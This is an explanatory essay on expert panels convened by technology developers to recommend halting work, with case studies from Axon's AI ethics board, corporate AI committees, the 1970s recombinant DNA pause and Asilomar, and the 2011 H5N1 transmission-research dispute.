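# When Developer-Convened Expert Panels Recommend Halting a Technology

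## Who convenes the panel and what counts as a halt

In 2019 Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice to keep facial recognition off its cameras, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). The board later voted eight to four against even a narrow trial of drones armed with Tasers, but a few weeks after the vote, in 2022, Axon announced plans for such drones, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

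Axon's board was a developer-convened panel, meaning a group of experts that a technology's developer, funder or industry brings together to advise on the developer's own work. The developer is whoever builds or pays for the technology, and may be a firm, a laboratory, a research community or a state agency. Since 1949, such panels have advised against building the hydrogen bomb, running certain experiments with genes and viruses, and selling or releasing AI products. Advice counts as a halt if the panel asks the developer to stop work, a trial or a product, either permanently or until the developer meets some condition. Some developers have complied for years, while others have gone ahead within months.

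### Conveners

Among AI companies, the convener is usually the company itself. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) distinguishes external boards, which are separate from the company and have a contract with it, from internal boards, whose members are employees. Internal boards can get information more easily, but senior management can disband them at will, and their members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome. An external board sees only what the company chooses to show it, and the company usually funds it. Meta, which owns Facebook, tried to make its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, less financially dependent on the company by paying several years of funding into a trust in advance.

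An industry body can convene a panel on behalf of many firms, so that no firm has to stop alone. US congressman Bill Foster described the usual objection to stopping alone in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report on ethics committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM. He said that a company asked to give up profit for the good of society will ask about its shareholders and competitors.

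Funders convene panels too, or act on their advice. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for most of SPICE, a climate engineering project that planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high. State agencies are sometimes both funder and builder. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for developing the hydrogen bomb, and the scientists who advised against it in 1949 sat on the commission's own advisory committee. No firm consults outsiders on the scale that governments do. According to Feinstein and Hemel's *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020), more than 75,000 outside experts serve on over a thousand US federal advisory committees.

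Scientists have also organised themselves through an academy, as molecular biologists did in 1974 when they asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). The people who ask for this kind of pause are among those who must observe it.

Several well-known halts fit the definition only in part. The committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM consisted of the companies' own executives and staff, so it is hard to tell the panel's decision from the company's. A similar problem arises when an AI company withholds a model after consulting outsiders, because the company may have already decided. In embryo editing and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), expert groups have addressed researchers who never convened them and may not accept their authority. Clinical trials fit better, because the sponsor usually appoints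 the data monitoring committee, the independent experts who see interim results. However, the committee advises only on stopping one study, and development of the drug may continue. Committees that advise a drug regulator don't serve the developer, but they are useful for comparison because they vote often enough for the results to be counted.

### Grades of power

Most panels can only make recommendations, which the developer may decline. Axon set up its board to guide and advise, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The U.S. Code similarly limits federal advisory committees to giving advice unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, and leaves the decision to the President or a federal officer.

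A gate is a point that the developer has agreed not to pass without approval. A developer with an advisory panel proceeds unless it chooses to follow advice to stop, but at a gate it must wait for approval, so delay or silence also halts the project. SPICE had such a gate. Its founders agreed that the field trial could not begin until the project had met certain conditions, as one scientist explained in comments to the Science Media Centre. EPSRC did not give the go-ahead. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, the SPICE team explained that it could not spend EPSRC's money on something EPSRC had told it not to do.

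A binding decision obliges the developer to carry it out. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make such decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, whose binding rulings concern individual posts. Facebook committed in *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021) to restore or remove content as the board determined, but it treated the board's policy recommendations as advisory, so a recommendation to withdraw a product would have been advisory too. A binding decision still rests on a contract, so the worst legal consequence of disobeying it is liability for breach, and the contract may let the company's directors override the board under set conditions.

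A panel without legal power can still make it hard for the developer to refuse its advice. According to Schuett and colleagues, the board can publish its advice, members can resign or threaten to, employees can leave, and shareholders can press the company. None of these depends on how much power the board's charter gives it. An advisory panel whose members are ready to resign in public may therefore have more influence than its charter suggests, at least with a developer that cares about its reputation or has trouble hiring.

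### What panels ask for

A panel may want a permanent stop, as most of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers did in 1949 when they wrote that nobody should ever build the hydrogen bomb. It may instead ask for a pause until the developer meets a condition, and the wording of that condition then matters a good deal. In October 2020 a committee of about twenty managers, social scientists and engineers at Google's cloud business voted unanimously against building an AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. The system would have learned from past lending and might have repeated its discrimination. According to Euronews, Google Cloud then adopted a policy of turning down all deals related to creditworthiness until it could resolve such concerns. The policy included no test for when the concerns were resolved, and the company would judge that for itself.

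The Axon AI Ethics Board was more exact, saying that face recognition should not be used on body cameras at least until it was far more accurate and performed equally well across races, ethnicities, genders and other groups. An outsider with the right data could check the second condition. The board promised only that, once Axon had met these conditions, it would reconsider whether this use could ever be ethical.

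Other requests let the work continue but restrict what leaves the laboratory. Redaction means publishing a result without the parts that would help someone misuse it. A US biosecurity board asked for this in 2011 for two papers on bird flu. Limited release means giving some users a product under certain conditions. Microsoft's panel spent more than two years on software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample, and in February 2021 approved its full release with restrictions. Microsoft would verify that the person had consented, and specially trained staff would approve each purchase. Staged release, a term OpenAI coined for its language model GPT-2, means releasing a smaller version of a model first, and larger ones only if nobody seriously misuses the first.

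A moratorium, by contrast, is an agreement among many developers to pause a defined kind of work, so it needs the consent of people who may never have met the panel.

A firm that agrees to a panel's request to verify consent keeps its product and revenue, while a firm that agrees to a permanent stop loses both. Counting each as one success for the panel will make panels look stronger than they are.

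### Outcomes

What happens to a recommendation falls under one of five headings.

- Held: the developer does what the panel recommended for as long as the panel asked, or until it has met the panel's conditions.
- Held and later reversed: the developer complies, then resumes without having met the conditions.
- Overridden: the developer, or an authority above it, goes ahead against the recommendation. President Truman did this with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.
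- Displaced: the halted work continues with someone whom the panel does not bind. A lender that Google Cloud turns away, for instance, can take its data to another vendor.
- Made moot: something else removes the question. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic IBM's ethics board declined a client's request to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Six months later IBM announced that it was giving up its face-recognition service altogether, and the narrower refusal no longer mattered.

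The headings apply to recommendations, so one panel can fall under several. The right heading can also change over time. Axon's 2019 decision on facial recognition belonged under "held" until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on Axon cameras, as the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reported. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the test early-stage field research and said the technology had become significantly more accurate. But the company also acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. By Axon's own account, then, the technology did not yet perform equally well across races, so "held and later reversed" is the better description.

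### Did the panel cause the halt?

A developer may halt a technology for its own reasons, even after a panel recommends halting it. When Axon declined to put facial recognition on its cameras, Smith cited both the board's recommendation and the technology's limitations. The company had already told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. The Daily Herald reported that a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a broader debate about racial injustice also helped push Axon and larger technology companies to pause sales of facial recognition to police. The board's recommendation may have given Axon its reason for the decision, prompted the announcement, or only supplied the wording.

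The board had been meeting since April 2018, and it asked to hear about products before Axon began designing them, when plans are easiest to change. Advice that works at that stage leaves no cancelled project behind, so the absence of a project counts less against the board than it first appears to.

Matthijs Maas described the opposite mistake in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which examined technologies that states and others delayed or gave up, from nuclear-powered aircraft to weather weapons. He argued that when a state held back out of concern about risk, cost or morality, later observers tend to assume that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. In some cases the decision-makers did think the technology unworkable or redundant. In others political infighting or diplomatic bargaining seems to have decided the matter, and in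 a few the concern about risk or public pressure was apparently real.

One way to narrow the question is to count only halts in which the developer gave up something valuable. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms to others. Google Cloud's refusal fits the first criterion well, since the unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Whether it refused because of harms to others is harder to judge, because Google, Microsoft and IBM all told Reuters that acting responsibly was in their financial interest, and a firm that avoids a scandal over biased lending protects itself as well as the borrowers.

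When a developer's motives are unclear, the order of events can help show whether a panel's recommendation was enough to cause a halt. The board voted against the Taser drone, but Axon then announced a much larger drone programme. The company halted the plan on June 6, 2022, after nine board members had resigned, as Balsamo reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022), so the recommendation alone had not been enough to stop it. Few cases have so clear a sequence. Feinstein and Hemel wrote that little is known about how US federal committees, a far larger group, influence agency decisions.

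### Which cases come to light?

Advice that a developer accepts in private rarely becomes public. Axon's board members had signed confidentiality agreements that let them discuss a technology once the company made it public, but required them to stay silent if it never reached production. They could therefore discuss a product that Axon launched against their advice, but not one that it dropped early because of their advice. The resigning members did mention one such success, the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media sites, but they did so in the statement that announced their quarrel with the company. They also wrote that Axon had rejected their advice on earlier occasions, which they did not specify.

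The vetoes at Google, Microsoft and IBM became public only because the companies' ethics chiefs agreed to interviews in 2021, nearly a year after the credit-scoring vote. This introduces another bias, since an ethics chief who talks to a reporter is likely to choose decisions that reflect well on the firm. Failures can become public without the company's cooperation. Google announced an outside council on AI in 2019 and closed it a week later, after staff petitioned against two of its members. The council became a standard example of a failed ethics board, although it had little time to give advice.

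Maas found the same imbalance in the history of weapons, where failures of arms control are better remembered than weapons that nobody built. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and Maas thought that a survey of documented cases like these probably understates how often restraint occurs. If so, famous disputes are a poor guide to how often developers follow their panels' advice. Estimating that requires panels that vote regularly and on the record, whether or not anyone objects.

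A complete record of a panel's votes would still omit advice the panel never gave because it expected a refusal. Scientists advising the British government early in the COVID-19 pandemic did not seriously consider a lockdown, partly because they believed extreme measures would be politically unacceptable, as members later told interviewers. If a panel withholds advice it expects the developer to reject, the developer could have a high rate of compliance while hardly changing its plans.

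## Funding rules and the recombinant DNA pause

The molecular biologists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had authority only over their own laboratories. But such research depended on public money, much of which, in the United States, came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research. Within two years the NIH had made the biologists' advice a condition of its grants.

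### What the biologists feared

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA from two sources with a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that cuts at one specific short sequence. The enzyme EcoRI, which Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) isolated in 1972, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to the ends of any other DNA it has cut. A second enzyme seals the join. If one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy alongside their own, a bacterium that takes up the joined ring copies the foreign piece too and passes it to its descendants, producing a colony of clones that all carry it. In March 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford put a ring made from two plasmids into the bacterium *E. coli*. By October, with the Stanford graduate student John Morrow, they had put frog DNA into *E. coli* the same way.

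*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) dates the first alarm to June 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to join bacterial DNA to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the work at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the virus's genes would end up in a bacterium that grows in people. The bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Nobody had shown that SV40 causes cancer in humans, and millions of people had received polio vaccine from a period when some lots contained the virus, with no visible change in cancer rates. But laboratory habits were poor. When Berg had his staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial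 Fate* (Yi, 2025).

Berg put off the bacterial experiment in late 1971, but the halt covered only his laboratory. Mertz found in 1972 how easily DNA cut with EcoRI could be joined, but sterilised her joined molecules instead of putting them into bacteria. Yi argues that the suspension gave Berg's rivals Boyer and Cohen the chance to clone genes first, using plasmids that carried no virus genes.

### The 1974 letter

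Boyer described the plasmid work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll, who chaired the meeting, warned the Academy's president that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public (Singer and Soll, 1973). They asked for a study committee that could recommend guidelines if it thought them necessary, but did not mention a pause.

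The Academy gave the task to Berg, who invited six colleagues to MIT for a one-day meeting on 17 April 1974. Berg later recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Four more scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, joined the seven in signing a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The signatories pledged to defer two types of experiment and asked scientists throughout the world to join them. The first type would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

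The signatories also asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

The letter's signatories requested something narrower than the moratorium on recombinant DNA research described in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Researchers could continue joining most kinds of bacterial DNA. The signatories asked only that they carefully weigh any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, so Morrow's frog experiment would have remained permissible.

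The condition for resuming was also easy to satisfy. The pause was to last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. The signatories did not say how much evaluation was enough.

### Asilomar

About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The NIH was the main funder. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers, told the opening session that if those present could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

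The participants knew little more about the hazards than they had in July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. There had been more progress on containment, the other half of the condition. The participants realised that they could construct bacteria and plasmids that hardly multiply outside a laboratory, and thought that these might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Such organisms were still in development, so the decision to resume rested partly on the expectation that they would work.

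The first principle was that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the second was that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and colleagues set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, workers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the next, they also could not pipette by mouth and had to use safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols. Moderate-risk work required gloves, rooms under negative pressure and weakened hosts. High-risk work required airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and hosts that had passed rigorous tests.

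| Experiment | July 1974 letter | 1975 Asilomar statement |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin genes in bacteria | Defer if the strain lacks them | Defer |
| New antibiotic resistance | Defer | For established human pathogens, moderate or high containment |
| Animal virus DNA in bacteria | Defer | Moderate containment, usually with weakened hosts |
| DNA from mammals and birds in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Moderate containment with weakened hosts |
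| DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate rule | Defer |
| More than 10 litres of culture able to make harmful products | No separate rule | Defer |

The conference, usually remembered as the end of the pause, did end it for work with animal viruses, but the participants asked for tighter restrictions on mammalian genes than the letter had. Several laboratories most wanted to clone those genes, especially the insulin gene, so the new rules restricted the most sought-after experiments more than the pause had.

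### A condition of the grant

According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research on the day the conference ended. The full guidelines, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976, graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and specified which bacteria and plasmids researchers could use in them. An institution that took NIH money had to name an investigator responsible for safety, and any problems had to be reported to its biosafety committee.

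Under the guidelines, the committee could recommend a new plasmid, but nobody could use it until the NIH director had certified it. The committee met quarterly, while even a few days mattered to the laboratories racing to clone insulin.

### Breaches

The voluntary pause held for its seven months, though its terms were undemanding. Cook-Deegan knew of no violation, and the National Library of Medicine calls the pause "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a secret experiment remains possible. But a scientist would have had to publish the results to get credit for them, which would have exposed the breach.

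The guidelines faced a harder test at UCSF. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, pending more data. Boyer phoned the news from Miami to his laboratory, which passed it to Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months and apparently did not know that approval differed from certification. Ullrich used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene, and a colleague, Peter Seeburg, used it for rat growth hormone. At a meeting on 4 February the laboratory learned that the NIH had not certified pBR322. The group kept working with the insulin clones anyway and confirmed in early March that one contained the gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. UCSF announced the result on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

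A reporter for *Science* exposed the breach in September. *DNA Violations* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) reported that other scientists were by then asking how the group had finished so fast, since a Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Inquiries at UCSF and the NIH ended with no further action, but in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case relied on facts that those inquiries had not uncovered. Cook-Deegan calls the violation initially inadvertent, which is fair for January but hardly describes the weeks after 4 February. The violation created no real danger, since later tests found pBR322 safer than the plasmids that researchers were allowed to use. It still mattered, because an approval requirement loses much of its force if researchers who believe they know better can go ahead early. According to Yi, one observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory thought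 it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Two other cases show how the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped to write the guidelines but thought the hazards were imaginary. When an environmental group found that the NIH had no signed safety agreement for his experiments, the NIH froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months, although investigators eventually concluded that he had followed the rules. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without telling them that he was using it. The guidelines still applied abroad because they covered any molecule made with federal research money. The NIH ended several of his grants, and for three years he had to attach its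 investigation report to new applications.

Cook-Deegan counts only two violations of the guidelines, one at UCSF and one by Cline. That is probably a minimum, because it took a journalist, a freedom of information request and rumours among blood specialists to bring the three cases to light, and the NIH office in charge admitted that it was "desperately understaffed".

### Laboratories abroad

Neither the Academy nor the NIH had authority over scientists in other countries, and some of those scientists distrusted the letter. Charles Weissmann, who ran a molecular biology institute in Zurich, recalled that a colleague suspected the Americans of discouraging everyone else from taking up a technique that they would keep exploring themselves. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the Europeans responded without defying the pause. Weissmann and others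 pressed the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a scientists' association, for laboratories safe enough for the experiments. Britain set up its own committee of experts within days of the letter, and EMBO helped pay for Europeans to attend Asilomar.

When the NIH guidelines came out, most of western Europe could adopt them or a stricter British code. EMBO's advisers favoured the American rules but considered them the upper limit of what was necessary. They worried that Europe would fall behind if its rules were tighter than America's. It soon became clear that American research could likewise fall behind if Europe's rules were looser. In 1977 French and EMBO advisers approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a P3 laboratory, although American rules would have required P4. John Tooze of EMBO argued for looser rules at an NIH hearing that December, and the *New York Times*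 reported that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not.

In January 1978, American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. The NIH built most of their advice into the revised guidelines of December 1978, and anyone who wanted special precautions now had to justify them. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalled that a spoof Vatican telegram reading "Habemus regimen recombinatum" marked the occasion.

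The loosening of the rules followed the procedure that scientists had laid down at Asilomar, where participants said that precautions should start high and change as evidence came in. By late 1977, biologists broadly agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. Some evidence arrived only after the rules had changed, but it supported the decision. In EMBO's own experiment, reported by early 1980, none of the joined molecules tested was as infective in mouse cells as the plain virus DNA. However, competition between countries probably determined how quickly the rules changed.

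### Companies

NIH grant conditions did not apply to firms without NIH grants. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily, but historians writing for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025 give a more mixed account.

Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, less than two years after signing the letter. Cloning the human insulin gene would have required a P4 laboratory, which Boyer was reluctant to use, so Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope Hospital to build an artificial gene instead. Yi describes this as bypassing the guidelines, but it also made the experiment safer. The strictest rules existed because a fragment of natural animal DNA might contain an unknown virus, whereas a synthetic gene contains only what the chemist puts there. By September 1978, bacteria were making human insulin. Another Californian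 firm, Cetus, put its laboratories in Emeryville to avoid regulation in neighbouring Berkeley. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped the city would not enforce them.

A university patent was another possible way to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. Stanford applied to patent Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Cohen later said that the university would require industrial licensees to obey the guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that the patent regulated anyone in practice.

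Cities had firmer powers. In the summer of 1976, the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, suspended all recombinant DNA work in the city (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had read about a P3 laboratory Harvard planned to build in a crowded neighbourhood. A review board of residents recommended letting the research continue under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. In 1977 the council adopted those rules as a public health ordinance, with a ban on P4 work. David Baltimore complained to MIT that he could not do experiments the NIH allowed.

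The ordinance could bind companies, which the NIH could not do, yet the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers reasoned that Cambridge had already had its fight over recombinant DNA, while nobody could predict what the neighbouring towns would do. Biogen also helped revise the ordinance, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978. Its main demand was that the council should not be able to withdraw permission every year. Scheffler concludes that local rules helped the industry grow around Boston, where ninety communities had them by 2024. Firms did not always work as safely as their permits implied. In 1982, for example, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

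### Why did researchers comply?

Most of the usual explanations concern events after February 1975. The NIH rules, the Cambridge ordinance and the bills in Congress did not exist in 1974, so they cannot directly explain why biologists kept to the pause that year.

The field's small size helps to explain why scientists observed the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the signatories included the leaders of several of them. Boyer's laboratory was also a major source of EcoRI. Before the letter appeared, two signatories presented its contents at meetings in Belgium and New York, and the Belgian audience generally agreed. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to face the same few dozen colleagues at the next conference. Embryo editing, by contrast, later spread to people who had no such ties to those calling for restraint.

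The request also required little sacrifice, since it covered only two types of experiment and a meeting was planned within months. Cook-Deegan compares the biologists to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines. The comparison fits those already in front better than the Europeans, who feared being shut out. Stanford's patent application suggests that this fear was reasonable, since two of the people asking others to wait stood to be recognised as the technique's inventors.

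Many biologists were also worried, but their fear faded as the evidence improved and the rewards grew. By 1977, researchers needed other reasons to comply, and the main one was the conditions attached to their grants. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the NIH could set standards because it was both the main funder of the research and the leading laboratory in biomedicine. Even researchers who disliked the rules, such as Thomas, still needed grants to continue their work.

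Congress added pressure by introducing sixteen bills to regulate the research over a few years, and in early 1977 most people in Washington expected one to pass. Fredrickson, as NIH director, could tell scientists who resented his committee that legislation would be worse. Cook-Deegan thinks that if news of the UCSF breach had come out that spring, it might have led to a law with less flexible review. By the time the story broke, the bills were losing momentum. The NIH had added non-scientists to its committee, biologists increasingly thought the risk was low, the first cloned genes had shown that the method was useful, and scientists had lobbied hard against legislation.

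None of this would have produced agreement so quickly without a technical way to resume the research. Without weakened bacteria, the participants at Asilomar would have had to choose between extending a seven-month pause and abandoning it with the hazards still unknown. Developing them also gave researchers something to work on while they waited. The Cambridge health commissioner made the same argument when biologists complained that they lacked organisms safe enough for the city's rules, replying that this seemed a good reason to create some.

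### What the scientists left off the agenda

Baltimore told the opening session at Asilomar not to discuss the genetic engineering of human beings or the use of gene splicing for weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not invite him. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants that such decisions needed public participation.

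Critics have criticized these choices ever since. Yi cites the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, and the historian Benjamin Hurlbut, among others, for the view that the participants reduced a social question to a technical one. The historian Susan Wright has stressed that Congress never regulated private research, which she calls a "non-decision", and that control of the technique stayed largely with scientists.

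The early membership of the NIH committee supports the critics. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that one of its 16 members was not a scientist, and that David Hogness, a recombinant DNA researcher who had signed the 1974 letter, led the group that drafted the guidelines. Jonathan King of Science for the People compared this to having General Motors' chairman write the specifications for safety belts. Scientists also did not necessarily share the public's idea of an acceptable risk. At a 1973 conference on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save.

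The organisers answered that ethical and political disputes would obscure the discussion of biohazards, which was urgent and within the participants' competence. Biological weapons, one of the excluded subjects, did have another forum. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into effect a month after Asilomar. Human genetic engineering had no comparable forum until the 1980s, when a presidential commission and then the NIH committee took up gene therapy.

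Cook-Deegan provides a stronger defence by comparing recombinant DNA with research on human fetuses. Experiments could show whether a bacterium was dangerous, so the restrictions could loosen as results came in, but they could not settle the moral status of a fetus. Congress and successive administrations blocked federal funding for much fetal research for most of 23 years. A wider agenda at Asilomar might have ended the same way. Cook-Deegan also argues that rigid legislation would have been a serious error, because the technique proved very useful and its hazards small.

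The charge that scientists used self-regulation to forestall a law fits 1977 better than 1974. In the 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and the other signatories asked a federal agency to oversee the work and write guidelines, which suggests they weren't trying to keep the government out. The organised lobbying came later, when Congress was considering laws, and Cohen was heavily involved.

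The silence about the patent is harder to defend. Berg learned of Stanford's application before the conference and feared that publicity would derail the talks on safety. He may have been right, but most participants then debated the risks without knowing that two of the technique's developers had a patent pending on it. Mertz had already given up recombinant DNA work altogether, later saying that society, rather than scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefits it.

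The Cambridge review board provides some evidence of what wider participation might have done. Its members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, and they did not have to worry about losing grants or colleagues. They too set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering as beyond their remit. After months of study, they accepted most of what the NIH had proposed, added some monitoring and further restrictions, and let the research go ahead.

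## Journals, grants and export licences in the bird flu dispute

In 2011 two research groups with NIH grants made forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. They do it to try to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The molecular biologists of 1974 had asked colleagues to wait before doing certain experiments, but both bird flu groups had already finished their work and sent their papers to journals, so the first dispute was over who should see the methods.

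### Two papers and a government board

The H5N1 virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with a known infection had died. Until these experiments, nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison both found evidence that it could by testing their viruses on ferrets, in which flu resembles the human disease in some respects. Fouchier sent his results to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Health officials could use the results to look for similar changes in wild viruses, but a hostile government or group might use them to make a virus that spreads between mammals.

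The journals, their reviewers and US officials recognised the second possibility before publication. In autumn 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to assess both manuscripts. The board is a committee of independent experts that advises federal agencies, including the NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

The board only partly fits the definition of a developer-convened panel. The government that convened it had also funded the research, so it was consulting experts about its own projects. But the people who would have to remove details from the papers were two virologists and the editors of two journals, none of whom had convened the board. The editors had no NIH grant at stake, and Fouchier worked under Dutch law.

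### The advice to redact

The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS agreed and passed the advice on. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011) called the recommendations "non-binding".

Board members explained their unanimous recommendation in *Science* a month later, in an article included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the possible harm was unusually large, and they knew of no earlier recommendation like it in the life sciences. They called the situation "another Asilomar-type moment", though scientists at Asilomar had discussed how to do experiments safely, while the board was trying to keep the results of completed experiments from spreading.

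Scientific American (2012) reported that the authors and both journals accepted redaction on the condition that someone set up a way to give the missing details to researchers and health officials who needed them. The US government said it was working on this.

### The researchers' pause

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 39 flu researchers in all, announced in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012) that for 60 days they would stop trying to make highly pathogenic bird flu spread more easily among mammals and would do no experiments with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. One signatory, Robert Webster of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, also helped the board's members write their article in *Science*. The NIH, which funded both studies, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention promised to observe the pause too.

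The signatories were partly protecting themselves. Fouchier acknowledged that he and the other organisers had worried that a government might stop the research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The board's members had discussed a moratorium on communicating results of this kind, but the researchers instead stopped experiments and left open what would happen to the two papers.

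The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. In February, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva agreed that it should continue until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. The two groups had used laboratories at an enhanced version of biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. Canada had just restricted such work to level 4, a standard that only a few dozen laboratories in the world met. If other countries had done the same, most flu researchers could not have resumed the work.

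In October 2012 the pause's organisers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that anyone with approval from their government and institution should restart. In January 2013 they declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, on the ground that its aims had been "met in some countries" and nearly met in others. The researchers had kept their original promise and continued the pause for ten months longer than they first offered. They ended the extension a little before its condition was met everywhere, and the people who wanted to resume decided that this was close enough.

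### Why redaction failed

The 22 participants at the Geneva meeting had also rejected the plan to redact the papers. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security, then tried to work out who would qualify to see the removed details, which organisation would decide, and how recipients in many countries would keep them secret. They concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly, partly because the national and international laws involved were so complicated.

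They also doubted that redaction would hide much. Neither group had used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University who wanted strict controls on the research itself, said many flu researchers had already seen the papers, as Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

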